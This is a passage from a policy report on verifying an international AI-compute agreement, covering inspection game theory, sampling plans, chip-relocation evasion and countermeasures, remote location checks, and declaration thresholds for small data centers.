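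The IAEA's sample-size formula meets the same condition, since a state's chance of escaping is about the same however it divides the goal quantity among strata. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, called this feature valuable and derived smaller samples that preserve it. But the formula assumes that inspectors draw items separately within each stratum. If they instead concentrated their checks at a few data centers, they would have to treat whole sites as the items, as in the table, or the state could escape by concentrating the missing chips.

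The cost of a check affects where a state would cheat, although it should not affect how inspectors divide their checks among strata. In *Optimization of Safeguards Effort*, a study done under contract to the IAEA, Avenhaus, Frick and colleagues (1974) derived an approximate solution for a plant with several classes of material, in which the state falsifies more items in the classes that are expensive to check. If a check cost four times as much at small sites as elsewhere, the example country would take about 39 percent of its missing chips from small sites, which hold only 14 percent of the inventory.

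With real data centers, a state would have far more than three options. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, studied a similar problem at a uranium enrichment plant. They simulated many ways of cheating, estimated the probability of detecting each, and used a computer to solve the resulting game for an inspectorate with a fixed budget. A chip inspectorate could do the same for cheating plans that empty some sites fully and others partly.

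### Why inspectors should announce the rule

None of these probabilities depends on keeping the plan secret. Inspectors can publish how many visits they will make and how they choose the sites, as long as nobody can predict which sites will be drawn. Announcing the rule can even help them by solving a problem that arises when each side has to guess what the other will do.

Suppose that a round of inspections has a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion, that the state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping detection, and that the inspectorate values catching a diversion at 100 times the cost of a round. If the state always complied, the inspectorate would skip rounds to save money, but if the inspectorate skipped too many, the state would cheat. In equilibrium, the inspectorate holds a round in 56 percent of periods and the state cheats in about one period in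 90.

If the inspectorate instead commits to holding a round in slightly more than 56 percent of periods, and the state believes it, cheating has a negative expected value in every period, so the state complies. The inspectors do almost exactly the same amount of work as before. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, argue that it suits inspections because an inspectorate can announce its strategy and commit to it. Treaties can create this commitment by fixing the budget and the selection method in advance.

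The commitment also has to cover the timing of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspectorate with fewer visits than time periods, facing a state that sees each visit and is caught only if it violates the rules during a period with a visit. If the inspectorate commits to the right random schedule, the state complies until the last visit, after which it can cheat without being caught.

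If inspectors have one visit left for two months, and a state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, the best probability of visiting in the first month is one third. A probability of one half would make it more likely that the state could wait for the visit to pass and then cheat safely in the second month. A fixed annual quota of visits creates the same problem at the end of every year. An agreement could avoid it by holding an independent draw each month, so that the state never knew that the last visit had passed.

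The penalty needed to deter a state from cheating depends on what the state can observe. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) considered a year with one surprise visit and a thorough inspection at the end, neither of which makes mistakes. A state that can wait for the surprise visit before deciding whether to cheat is deterred only if the penalty for being caught is at least half the value of a full year of undetected violation. If the state has to decide in advance, 37 percent is enough. A government would know about every visit to its data centers, so an agreement on chips should assume the higher figure.

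However, according to *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012), an enforcer sometimes does better by waiting to see how much violation there is and then responding, instead of committing in advance. An inspectorate bound to a published lottery could not redirect its next visit to a site named by a whistleblower. It could keep the advantages of both commitment and flexibility by announcing a minimum program of random visits and holding a few more in reserve.

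### Detecting a diversion and deterring one

Detecting cheating and deterring it require different amounts of inspection. The detection probability is the chance that inspectors catch a state that cheats, while whether inspection deters the state depends on what it expects to gain and lose by cheating.

Avenhaus gives the simplest condition. Let d be the state's gain from an undetected violation and b its loss if inspectors catch it, with compliance worth zero. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − p) × d − p × b, which is negative when

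p > d/(b + d)

If the example country would gain half as much from an undetected diversion as it would lose by being caught, a detection probability above one third is enough to deter it. Inspectors would need to draw 41 chips from the whole list to exceed that probability, compared with 230 for a 90 percent chance of detection. The table gives the numbers for other ratios, and its last column gives the approximate number of sites inspectors would have to visit if the state emptied whole sites.

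| Gain from an undetected diversion, as a multiple of the loss if caught | Detection probability needed | Chips to draw from the whole list | Sites to visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% | 23 | 22 |
| One half | 33% | 41 | 37 |
| Equal | 50% | 69 | 60 |
| Four times | 80% | 161 | 115 |
| Nine times | 90% | 230 | 150 |

The plan with 20 visits has an 18 percent chance of finding an emptied large site, so it would deter the state only if the penalty for being caught were at least four and a half times the value of the chips. Doubling the penalty is often cheaper than doubling the inspections, but governments may disagree about what the penalty is or doubt that anyone would impose it.

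*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development between a leading and a following country. In the paper's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 from one that the other side catches in time. A detection probability of 32 percent is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Holding that risk to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, or 230 checks instead of 39 in the example country.

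The payoffs in this example are assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the underlying national values. In Gan's model, the other country answers a secret advance by restarting its own development, but this threat is believable only if recovering its position is worth the added cost and danger. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the follower could catch up in 12 months at the start but in less than six months two years later. Inspectors would then have to work about twice as fast to keep the same deterrent, and in the example neither country would be willing to pay for it by that point.

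Inspections can also deter cheating by making it less rewarding. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) treats both the probability of detection and the value of evasion to the evader as things verification can change. If inspections pushed a state to take a few chips from each of thousands of servers, it would have to disturb far more servers and collect the chips from across the country before it could use them, reducing its gain from cheating.

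Governments may be content with deterrence if they could survive one successful violation. If a single forbidden training run would be catastrophic, they have more reason to insist on a high probability of detection, because deterrence does not protect them from a leader who misjudges the odds or does not fear the penalty.

### How far the theory can be trusted

Officials and political scientists have long complained that inspection models treat states as likely cheats even after they have ratified an agreement. Avenhaus replies that showing that compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what it would gain by cheating.

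A more practical worry is that the payoffs are unknown. The IAEA study of 1974 describes how this held up the use of game theory, because nobody could agree what a detected or undetected diversion was worth. The researchers made progress when they realized that the payoffs don't affect how inspectors should divide a given amount of work. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) makes the same distinction. Strategies for detecting a violation as early as possible depend only on technical quantities, such as the chance that a check works, while deterrence requires political judgments. An inspectorate can therefore justify its choice of sites without a theory of the government's motives, but it needs one to claim that its visits will deter cheating.

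The advice on dividing visits also holds if the state is not perfectly rational. The balanced plan guarantees a detection probability of about 18 or 19 percent against the state's best possible arrangement, and a careless state would be more likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues make the standard assumption that a state will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, but they note that practical considerations could lead it to take greater risks. Emptying one large site means removing 6,250 servers from a single building where hundreds of people might notice, while emptying 250 small sites means involving 250 sets of staff. Inspectors don't need to know which a government would find easier.

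Random inspections may still be predictable in practice. Avenhaus tested a simple game-theoretic model on ticket inspections in Munich's public transport. In the solution, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, so that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. Munich's actual figures came close to this. The model also implied that fines would cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of it. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors. Data-center operators could similarly anticipate inspections from visa applications, hotel bookings and flight schedules.

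The assumption of a single opponent fits a government that controls all its data centers, but not a country where companies decide for themselves. Suppose a company with 500,000 of the example country's chips secretly sold 1 percent of them. Only one chip in a thousand would be missing nationally, and 230 random draws would have a 21 percent chance of finding one. That chance might still deter the company if its own government punished such sales severely, since the loss from being caught would have to be only about four times the gain.

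With several independent suspects, inspectors must also decide whether to spread their effort among them. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, they should spread it when each additional unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and concentrate it on one suspect chosen at random when each unit adds more. Each additional chip check adds less, which favors spreading. If two companies might each be missing 1 percent of their chips, 115 checks at each would give each company a 69 percent chance of being caught. Making all 230 checks at one company chosen by coin toss would lower that chance to 45 percent. Travel time can favor concentrating. If preparation and travel for a visit took 32 hours and the inspectors had only 40, they could not complete either visit if they split the time, but they could make 16 checks if they chose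 one company.

Unlike a cheating state, a thief takes chips from wherever access is easiest, without regard to the national sampling plan. If 2,000 chips disappeared from one warehouse, 230 random draws would have only a 9 percent chance of finding any of them missing. The government would want to find the thief too, so the owner's stock counts are a better defense than international inspections. But if inspectors did find one of those 2,000 empty slots, they couldn't tell from the slot alone whether a thief or the state had taken the chip.

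All of these models also assume that the state moves no chips after the inspectors choose their sites. A state that could refill an emptied building before the inspectors arrived would have much better odds of avoiding detection than any in the tables above.

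## Can chips be moved to fill gaps before inspectors arrive?

With enough warning, a state can refill the sites that inspectors are about to visit. Suppose the example country has emptied 250 of its small sites to collect 50,000 chips for a secret project. Inspectors draw their usual 230 chips from the whole list, and on average only two or three of those are listed at emptied sites. If the government learns a day ahead which sites were chosen, it has to return fewer than 500 chips on average, or about 1 percent of what it took. A reserve of 1,000 chips, enough to refill five small sites, would be sufficient in 97 of 100 inspection rounds.

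In a shell game, a state moves chips between sites so that whichever site inspectors visit appears complete. Nuclear inspectors call the same trick borrowing, which the IAEA describes as temporarily transferring material between two facilities so that inspectors count it twice.

A country can more easily fill gaps with chips from other sites if inspectors only read labels, because any chip of the same model will pass once someone changes its sticker. If inspectors identify chips by their secret factory keys, the country has to bring back the exact chip that belongs in each empty slot.

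### How much detection the shell game costs

If a share D/N of the declared chips is missing and the state refills a fraction φ of the gaps before inspectors reach them, the share that inspectors can still find is (1 − φ) × D/N. The chance that n checks find at least one gap becomes

p = 1 − (1 − (1 − φ) × D/N)^n

With 50,000 of 5,000,000 chips missing, the results are as follows.

| Share of gaps filled in time | Detection with 230 checks | Checks needed for 90% detection |
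|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 230 |
| Half | 68% | 460 |
| Three quarters | 44% | 920 |
| Nine in ten | 21% | 2,302 |
| All | 0% | Impossible |

Extra checks can make up for the gaps that a slow or careless operator manages to fill, but they can't help if the operator fills every gap. As with fakes that are all equally good, the chance of detection is lower if the operator fills either every gap or none. If those two outcomes are equally likely, 230 checks give a 45 percent chance of detection.

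### Trucks against the clock

How many gaps a state can fill depends on how quickly it can truck servers back and reinstall them. An NVIDIA server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so two technicians with a lift can handle one. In an extreme case of fast installation, Elon Musk's company xAI began training on a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 2024, 19 days after the first rack arrived, or about 5,300 chips a day. The table applies that pace to the example country's sites.

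| Site to refill | Servers | Weight | Time at the Memphis pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (50,000 chips) | 6,250 | 815 tonnes | 9.5 days |
| Medium (4,000 chips) | 500 | 65 tonnes | 18 hours |
| Small (200 chips) | 25 | 3.3 tonnes | 55 minutes |

These times don't include removing the servers from wherever they were and driving them back. The Memphis crew was also far larger than most sites could find at a day's notice. But the crew had to build a network fit for training, which a site can skip if it only needs to pass an inspection.

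How much installation work an operator can skip when moving servers depends on what inspectors test. A server pushed into its rack with no cables attached passes a label check and a count. If inspectors insist on starting it, it also needs power and cooling. They could require any server they choose to start within minutes of their request.

Newer hardware is heavier but takes less time to service. NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 72 chips, weighs about 1.4 tonnes, draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. NVIDIA says technicians can assemble and service the cable-free trays in its successor, Vera Rubin, up to 18 times faster.

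Nuclear inspectors often give more notice than a chip inspectorate could safely give. Under the IAEA's standard agreement of 1972, the agency gives a week's notice of most routine inspections and 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widens inspectors' access, sets 24 hours for most other visits and two hours when inspectors already on a site ask to see another building there. With a week's notice, a state could refill any small or medium site in the example country, and perhaps most of a large one. With 24 hours, it could refill small sites easily and a medium one with a big, well-prepared crew. With two hours, it could refill only small sites, and only if the missing chips were close by.

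The 1972 agreement also lets the IAEA make a portion of its routine inspections without notice. Companies would resist unannounced inspections of their data centers because they would want time to cover equipment that outsiders should not see. Centrifuge plants that enrich uranium pose a similar problem because their design is secret. The IAEA inspects them through limited frequency unannounced access, in which inspectors may enter the sensitive halls at short notice but may only carry out agreed activities, such as looking around, taking samples and checking seals. A data-center agreement could likewise specify which aisles inspectors may walk down and what they may photograph, so that operators would have little left to hide when inspectors arrive.

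### Holding the chips still

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with missiles, which can also be moved. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors named the site only after landing in the country. The host then had one hour to stop treaty missiles and launchers from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, had similar limits on movement.

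The missile treaty blocked departures because inspectors worried that extra missiles would leave before they arrived. An agreement on chips would also have to block arrivals, because missing chips could be brought back before the inspection. Someone would have to enforce the freeze in the hours before inspectors reached the door, and the host government could hardly be trusted to do it. One solution is to freeze all movement of accelerators in the country for a day or two whenever an inspection round begins, so that any truckload of servers on the road would itself be a violation. The delay would cause little disruption, because if each of the example country's chips moved once in four years, about 3,400 would be due to move on an average day. A government willing to risk being caught could still move chips at night.

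Visiting several sites at once stops the same chips from passing two inspections. The IAEA carries out simultaneous inspections for this reason, at two or more facilities on the same day or within a short period. But if two inspectors went to each of the 153 sites that 230 random draws reach on average, a fully simultaneous round would take 306 inspectors, more than the IAEA had worldwide in 2021. A plan with 25 visits would need 50. Simultaneous visits also don't stop a site from filling gaps with chips from an uninspected site or from the secret project itself. They matter most where inspectors rely on labels, because if inspectors instead record each chip's certified identity, a chip that turns up at two sites in the same week will appear twice in their records, even if the visits were on different days.

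The IAEA can replace simultaneous visits to fuel factories with fewer surprise ones. Operators report each plant's current stock and shipments in almost real time through "mailbox declarations". Inspectors arrive on random dates, with little warning, and compare the latest declaration with what is there. The IAEA designed these short-notice random inspections to cover all transfers of material within a country, as well as borrowing, in which one site's material is used to hide a shortage at another.

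A data-center operator could submit an encrypted list of every serial number and rack position to a "mailbox" each evening, before anyone knew whether inspectors would come the next day. An operator with missing chips would have to choose every evening between reporting the gap and signing a false list. Without the mailbox, it could wait until inspectors came and then produce paperwork showing that the missing servers had left for repair the previous afternoon. The list could still be false, so the mailbox's value depends on the surprise visits that test it.

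Real shipments also give an owner a way to hide missing chips. Suppose each chip may move once a year and spends three days in transit. Up to 41,000 of the example country's chips could then be in transit at any moment, which is most of the goal quantity. A two-year minimum holding period, during which a chip must stay where the owner last declared it, would reduce this number to about 20,500. The draw should include chips in transit, which inspectors would check at their destination. The holding period also makes a recent arrival suspicious, but only if something other than the operator's own records shows when the chip arrived.

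Seals could provide evidence that chips stayed in place between inspections. A seal is a tag or wire that shows visible damage if someone opens whatever it closes, and checking whether it is intact takes seconds. If inspectors sealed a rack in March and found the seal intact in September, the servers inside would have been there throughout. But technicians would have to break seals to make repairs. At the fault rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite from a US supercomputing center, a site with 50,000 chips would replace about 225 of them annually, so technicians would break a seal about four times a week. Inspectors can't attend each repair. The IAEA mentions that some states let plant operators attach its electronic seals to items being shipped, and data centers could do something similar, with each seal recording when someone opened and closed it. But an operator who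 can legitimately open a rack could also take things out of it, so inspectors would need to give freshly resealed racks extra checks.

Cameras at the exits avoid this difficulty because they don't interfere with the racks. The example country's 500 large and medium sites hold 86 percent of its chips, and watching every loading dock and door at those sites is a large but finite job. Cameras can't show what is inside a crate, so the operator would have to log each departure and keep the crates available for random opening. A cheating state would turn to the 3,500 unwatched small sites, which hold 700,000 chips, 14 times the goal quantity. Inspectors would still need to make their usual 32 checks there at very short notice, but they could give the watched sites more warning because cameras would record anything brought back in.

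*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in Semiconductor Engineering, describes another way to keep chips in place, by having them regularly confirm that neighboring chips are present. To avoid leaving a trace, a state would then have to move whole groups together instead of taking a few accelerators from each of many racks, and groups are harder to put back in two hours than single servers.

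### Checking locations by signal delay

Between visits, inspectors could check chips' locations remotely by measuring how long the chips take to answer a message. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that trusted "landmark" servers in data centers around the world send a signal to a chip, and the delay before it responds sets a maximum distance. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives after one millisecond must be within 150 km of the landmark. Signals in optical fiber are about a third slower, so the likely limit is nearer 100 km. Using several landmarks narrows the possible locations to the area where their ranges overlap.

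The reply must be signed with the chip's secret key, or any computer could send it. An operator can add delay to make a chip look farther away but can't remove delay to make it look closer. Using a dummy server to forward the question to the real chip in another city also fails, because the extra distance adds delay. Satellite positioning is easier to fake, since a false signal can imitate the real one, and it often fails indoors. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded in 2024 that delay-based checks are harder to deceive than GPS but much less precise.

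Estimates of the accuracy of remote location checks differ. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill in the US Congress that would require location checks on exported chips, puts it at about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another outlet. Either is good enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. But two buildings 20 miles apart look like the same place, which is a serious weakness for an agreement between states. A truck can cover that distance in under an hour, so an operator given two hours' notice could reverse the diversions that remote checks miss.

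Remote checks would still make it harder to move chips between sites to fill gaps. If the example country gathered chips from 250 small sites across its territory, the checks would show some of them in the wrong place, so it would have to take chips from sites near the secret project. Inspectors could then concentrate on areas where declared sites are dense.

Inspectors can also find missing chips with fewer checks by sampling from the chips that fail to answer. Suppose 1 percent of the example country's chips are silent on any day because they are broken, switched off or in a warehouse, and that the 50,000 missing chips are silent as well. Half the silent chips would then be missing, and four random checks from the silent group would have a 94 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Sampling from the whole list would take 230 checks to reach a 90 percent chance. The advantage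 disappears if the state can make the missing chips appear to answer from their declared sites.

An operator could move chips undetected by extracting their keys. A cheap computer loaded with a copied key would answer location checks promptly from the declared site while the chip worked elsewhere. To prevent this, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by characteristics of its hardware. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. Chips in shipping or storage pose a simpler problem because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, delay-based checks reveal little about unplugged hardware.

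CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is the most thorough assessment so far of methods for checking chips' locations, made for the purpose of stopping smuggling. It judged whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and recommended a centralized system of signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only these two methods currently meet all four criteria. CSET considers mail-in inspection, video and inventory software insufficiently secure, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspection highly effective. In more than ten million scenarios that CSET simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks.

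That result doesn't carry over directly to an agreement between states. Moving a chip across a border changes the delay noticeably, and smugglers rarely have a laboratory for extracting keys. A government that hides chips 15 miles from their declared site faces neither obstacle. CSET calls the shortcomings of remote checks significant and says they have received too little attention. It sees the benefit of these checks as generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also wants a certified third party to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

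Industry has started with a weaker arrangement. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neocloud companies outside the United States, which rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS export-control audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about one in 200 of the AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. NVIDIA will also continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News pointed out that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement and no list of the models covered. The software relies on signed reports that work only on NVIDIA's two newest generations of chips. Because customers run the software themselves, the system depends heavily on those signatures. It was built to satisfy a national regulator, and a foreign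 inspectorate would need its own access to the data and its own landmarks before it could rely on the results.

### When to visit

If inspectors come on fixed dates, a country has little need to move chips between sites to fill gaps. With visits every January and July, it can take 50,000 chips in February, finish a month-long training run and return them in March. Random timing removes this safe period, but if checks are infrequent, the country may still return the chips before the next one. The IAEA notes that the chance of detecting an event depends on how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. For missing chips, the evidence lasts only while they are away.

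If inspectors spread 230 random checks evenly over six months and draw each day's checks independently, they are more likely to detect 50,000 missing chips the longer the chips are gone.

| Time the chips are away | Visits on fixed dates, chips back in time | Checks spread randomly over six months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0% | 8% |
| One month | 0% | 32% |
| Three months | 0% | 68% |
| Six months | Can't avoid a visit | 90% |

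Catching a month-long diversion 90 percent of the time would take 230 checks every month, about six times the effort. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities*, a 2001 paper in *Naval Research Logistics*, models sites that store many identical items and sets a critical time within which inspectors must detect illegal activity.

Game theory shows why inspection dates must be random and how much randomness helps. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models an operator who may start a violation at any point in a period and an inspector who can visit once before a thorough check at the end. The paper uses pollution as its example, but the same structure fits chips. As with the choice of sites, both sides have to randomize, because each could exploit a date that the other fixed in advance.

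In a one-year game where checks always find a violation, the inspector's best plan is to visit on a random date in roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates in that span more likely than earlier ones. After that, the final check is close enough that a visit adds little. An operator who also plays the best strategy can keep a violation undetected for an average of 4.4 months. If the visit has only a 90 percent chance of finding a violation, the game's formulas give 4.9 months. If operators fill nine gaps in ten before inspectors arrive, so that a visit succeeds only about a fifth of the time, the average rises to almost ten months.

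A data center always notices an inspection, although the model assumes that it doesn't. If the year's only visit came after four months, the government could wait for it and then cheat for the remaining eight. If the visit came after eight months, the government could cheat from the start and have eight months before inspectors arrived. One of these two strategies always allows at least six months of cheating, so with a single visible visit, random timing does no better than a fixed date in the middle of the year. Random timing helps inspectors only if another visit is always possible.

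If a round of 153 visits took ten weeks and no site could come up twice, each site would be safe from inspection for the rest of the round once inspectors had left. The country could empty a large site that evening and use its chips or, if inspectors relied on labels, move them to fill gaps at sites still on the schedule. Inspectors could counter this by drawing each day's sites from the full list, including those visited the day before. A large site would then come up about every 79 days on average, and a country that emptied it straight after a visit would have a 32 percent chance of being caught within a month. Inspectors would have to make about 230 trips in six months instead of 153, because they could no longer combine several checks at a large site into one visit.

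## How small a data center should be declared and inspected?

An agreement that exempted the example country's 3,500 small data centers would shorten the list of sites from 4,000 to 500, but it would cut inspectors' trips by only about a fifth. Inspectors who draw chips at random from the whole list go to a small site on about 32 of the 153 visits in a round.

In return, they would give up checking 700,000 chips, or 14 times the goal quantity. A government that knew this could take one in fourteen of those chips, or 50,000, with no risk of detection. Inspectors would still find every chip they asked for at the large and medium sites. Statisticians call a group of sites like this, each too small to matter alone but together holding many chips, a long tail.

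An exemption is safe only if all the exempt chips in the country add up to less than the goal quantity. In the example country, that would allow fewer than 250 exempt sites of 200 chips. To choose a size limit, negotiators therefore need to know how many sites fall below it.

### Where the world's AI chips are

Public data describe the largest sites well but the small ones poorly. Epoch AI finds AI data centers through satellite images, building permits and company statements, and its list had 99 sites in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. About a hundred sites may therefore hold nearly half of the world's capacity, much as the example country's 50 largest sites hold half its chips.

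That is well above the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten could cite, but progress may be slowing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the list already covered 44 percent in September with 86 sites. The next 13 sites added only two points, partly because the world total kept growing.

Epoch AI's list concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so not all the capacity it misses is in small sites. But Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s, could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Almost every operating site for which it publishes capacity figures has more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100. An older dataset, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), also excluded smaller systems. It counted only those with at least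 1 percent of the leading system's performance, and covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity.

The world total is also less certain than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to 20.2 million chips, but Epoch AI gives that total in H100-equivalents, so a registry of serial numbers would have a different number of entries. The total is also out of date, because companies add capacity every quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who holds the chips, leaves out smuggled chips and does not cover where owners keep theirs.

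The closest evidence on the number of small sites is a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It covers data centers of every kind, most of them without AI chips. Between 335 and 1,325 used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and between 10,000 and 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Between 1 and 13 percent of the data centers above 0.1 megawatts were therefore also above 10 megawatts. If even a small share of the smaller data centers have AI chips, there are more small AI sites in reality than in the example country.

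### The limits in actual proposals

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest threshold for a site, requiring a party to declare any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. A building could hold two standard eight-H100 servers undeclared, but adding a third would bring all of them under the agreement. The threshold is based partly on the draft's limits on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. They also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many. Scher and colleagues expect the threshold to be hard to enforce, but think the agreement might still have to lower it to eight.

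For its registry of exported chips, CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer, as long as that part of the market stays small. Because the limit applies to each purchase, a buyer could stay under it by making many small purchases. The paper cites an existing US rule, § 740.3 of the export regulations, which lets low-value shipments through and forbids exporters to split orders to get under the limit, but notes that smugglers could ignore the ban.

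Two other proposals define the limit by computing speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a license for clusters above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the limit at 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s.

The table shows how many undeclared sites, each just within the declaration limit, a country would need to hold two amounts of hardware: the example country's goal quantity, and the 390 H100s that could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in a month.

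| Largest undeclared site | Where the limit comes from | Sites needed for 50,000 chips | Sites needed for 390 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | Scher and colleagues | 3,125 | 25 |
| About 100 | *A Narrow Path* | 500 | 4 |
| About 1,000 | *Keep the Future Human* | 50 | 1 |
| About 10,000 | The smallest site that satellites reliably detect | 5 | 1 |

A declaration limit of 100 chips would make it very difficult to hide 50,000, since a government would have to staff and supply 500 secret rooms. The same limit would be nearly useless against a goal quantity of 390 chips, which would fit in four rooms. A limit of 1,000 would remove every small site in the example country from the declared list.

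Chips in separate rooms are less useful than chips in one hall, because training a model requires fast links between them. But nobody outside the government has a list of its undeclared chips, so it could move them into a single building without an inspector noticing any missing.

### Splitting chips to stay below the limit

Any limit gives owners a reason to divide their chips. Under a limit of 16, a company with 3,200 chips could put them in 200 rooms and declare nothing. The company might only want to avoid paperwork, but the chips would be missing from the inventory just as if it were hiding them.

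Negotiators could start by defining a site more broadly than a street address. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data center, usually when they are less than 10 km apart. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a task together. Their draft also forbids owners from rotating chips among sites or splitting up a cluster to escape declaration. These rules would settle disputes about rooms that inspectors know of, but unlisted rooms would need a different remedy.

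A limit on each owner's total would be harder to evade. If an owner with more than 16 chips had to declare all of them, dividing them among rooms would not exempt any. The limit would also cover most of the world's AI computing power at once, because five companies owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government's AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025 and withdrawn that May, used a similar limit, under which a buyer in most countries could have imported the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without an ordinary license. An owner could try to evade such a limit by dividing its chips among shell companies, so inspectors would need the chip makers' sales records to see who had paid.

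Nuclear safeguards go further and limit the total exemption for a whole country. Under the IAEA's 1972 standard agreement, a state can ask the agency to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium or its equivalent. That is an eighth of a significant quantity, and a state cannot raise the limit by spreading material among laboratories. An eighth of the example country's goal quantity would be 6,250 chips, or 31 small sites.

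The agreement also allows at most one routine inspection a year at places that hold or handle no more than the equivalent of 5 kg of plutonium. Copying this rule for data centers would not reduce the work much, because visiting each of the example country's 3,950 small and medium sites once a year would take about 26 times as many trips as a full round of random checks.

The IAEA's experience is also a reason not to exempt anyone from reporting. From the 1970s, states with very little nuclear material could sign a small quantities protocol that suspended most safeguards, including the duty to submit an initial inventory, so the agency had no way to confirm that a state qualified. In 2005 its governing board revised the protocol to require the inventory and to let inspectors in.

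### Declaring everything and inspecting some of it

Data centers too small for routine inspection could still be required to declare their chips. Their operators could send in a list of serial numbers once a year, which is little work for a room with 25 servers, and inspectors could visit only a few of these sites. The table shows the effect of fewer visits in the example country if inspectors checked one randomly drawn chip at each small site they visited.

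| Visits to small sites in a round | Chance of detecting 50,000 chips missing from them | Missing chips needed for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91% | 49,000 |
| 16 | 69% | 94,000 |
| 8 | 45% | 175,000 |
| 4 | 26% | 306,000 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

A cheating government would choose the small sites, so these lower figures would become the detection probability of the whole scheme. Four visits would still be much better than none, because they would deter a government that expected to lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain from cheating, and would make it risky to empty many of the small sites.

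Mail-in checks could replace some visits. However, on average only two or three of 32 requests would be for missing chips, and a government could fetch those from the secret site and mail them in. Remote location checks would at least force the government to hide the chips near their declared location.

The other way to deal with the tail of small sites is to move their chips into larger ones. Under the MIRI draft, the international body could order a party to move its chips into fewer monitored facilities, and inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within about 12 hours. Owners of small clusters would use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving the example country's 700,000 small-site chips into medium-sized halls would require 175 new halls and cut the number of sites from 4,000 to 675.

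That would take time because the halls would have to be built. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could start with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and add those above 10,000 in the next thirty. They caution that this would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

### As dangerous uses need fewer chips

A limit that is right today would soon be too high. Scher and colleagues expect that it would have to fall threefold each year if algorithm research continues, so a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to 333 after one year, 111 after two and 37 after three. The draft's limit of 16 would fall below a single H100 within three years, and the agreement would then have to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

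Each cut in the limit would also cover many more owners. Based on Pilz and Heim's figures, lowering the limit from 10,000 H100s to 100 would raise the number of data centers above it from at most about 1,000 to at least 10,000. If the limit fell to a third of its level each year, it would take a little over four years to reach 100.

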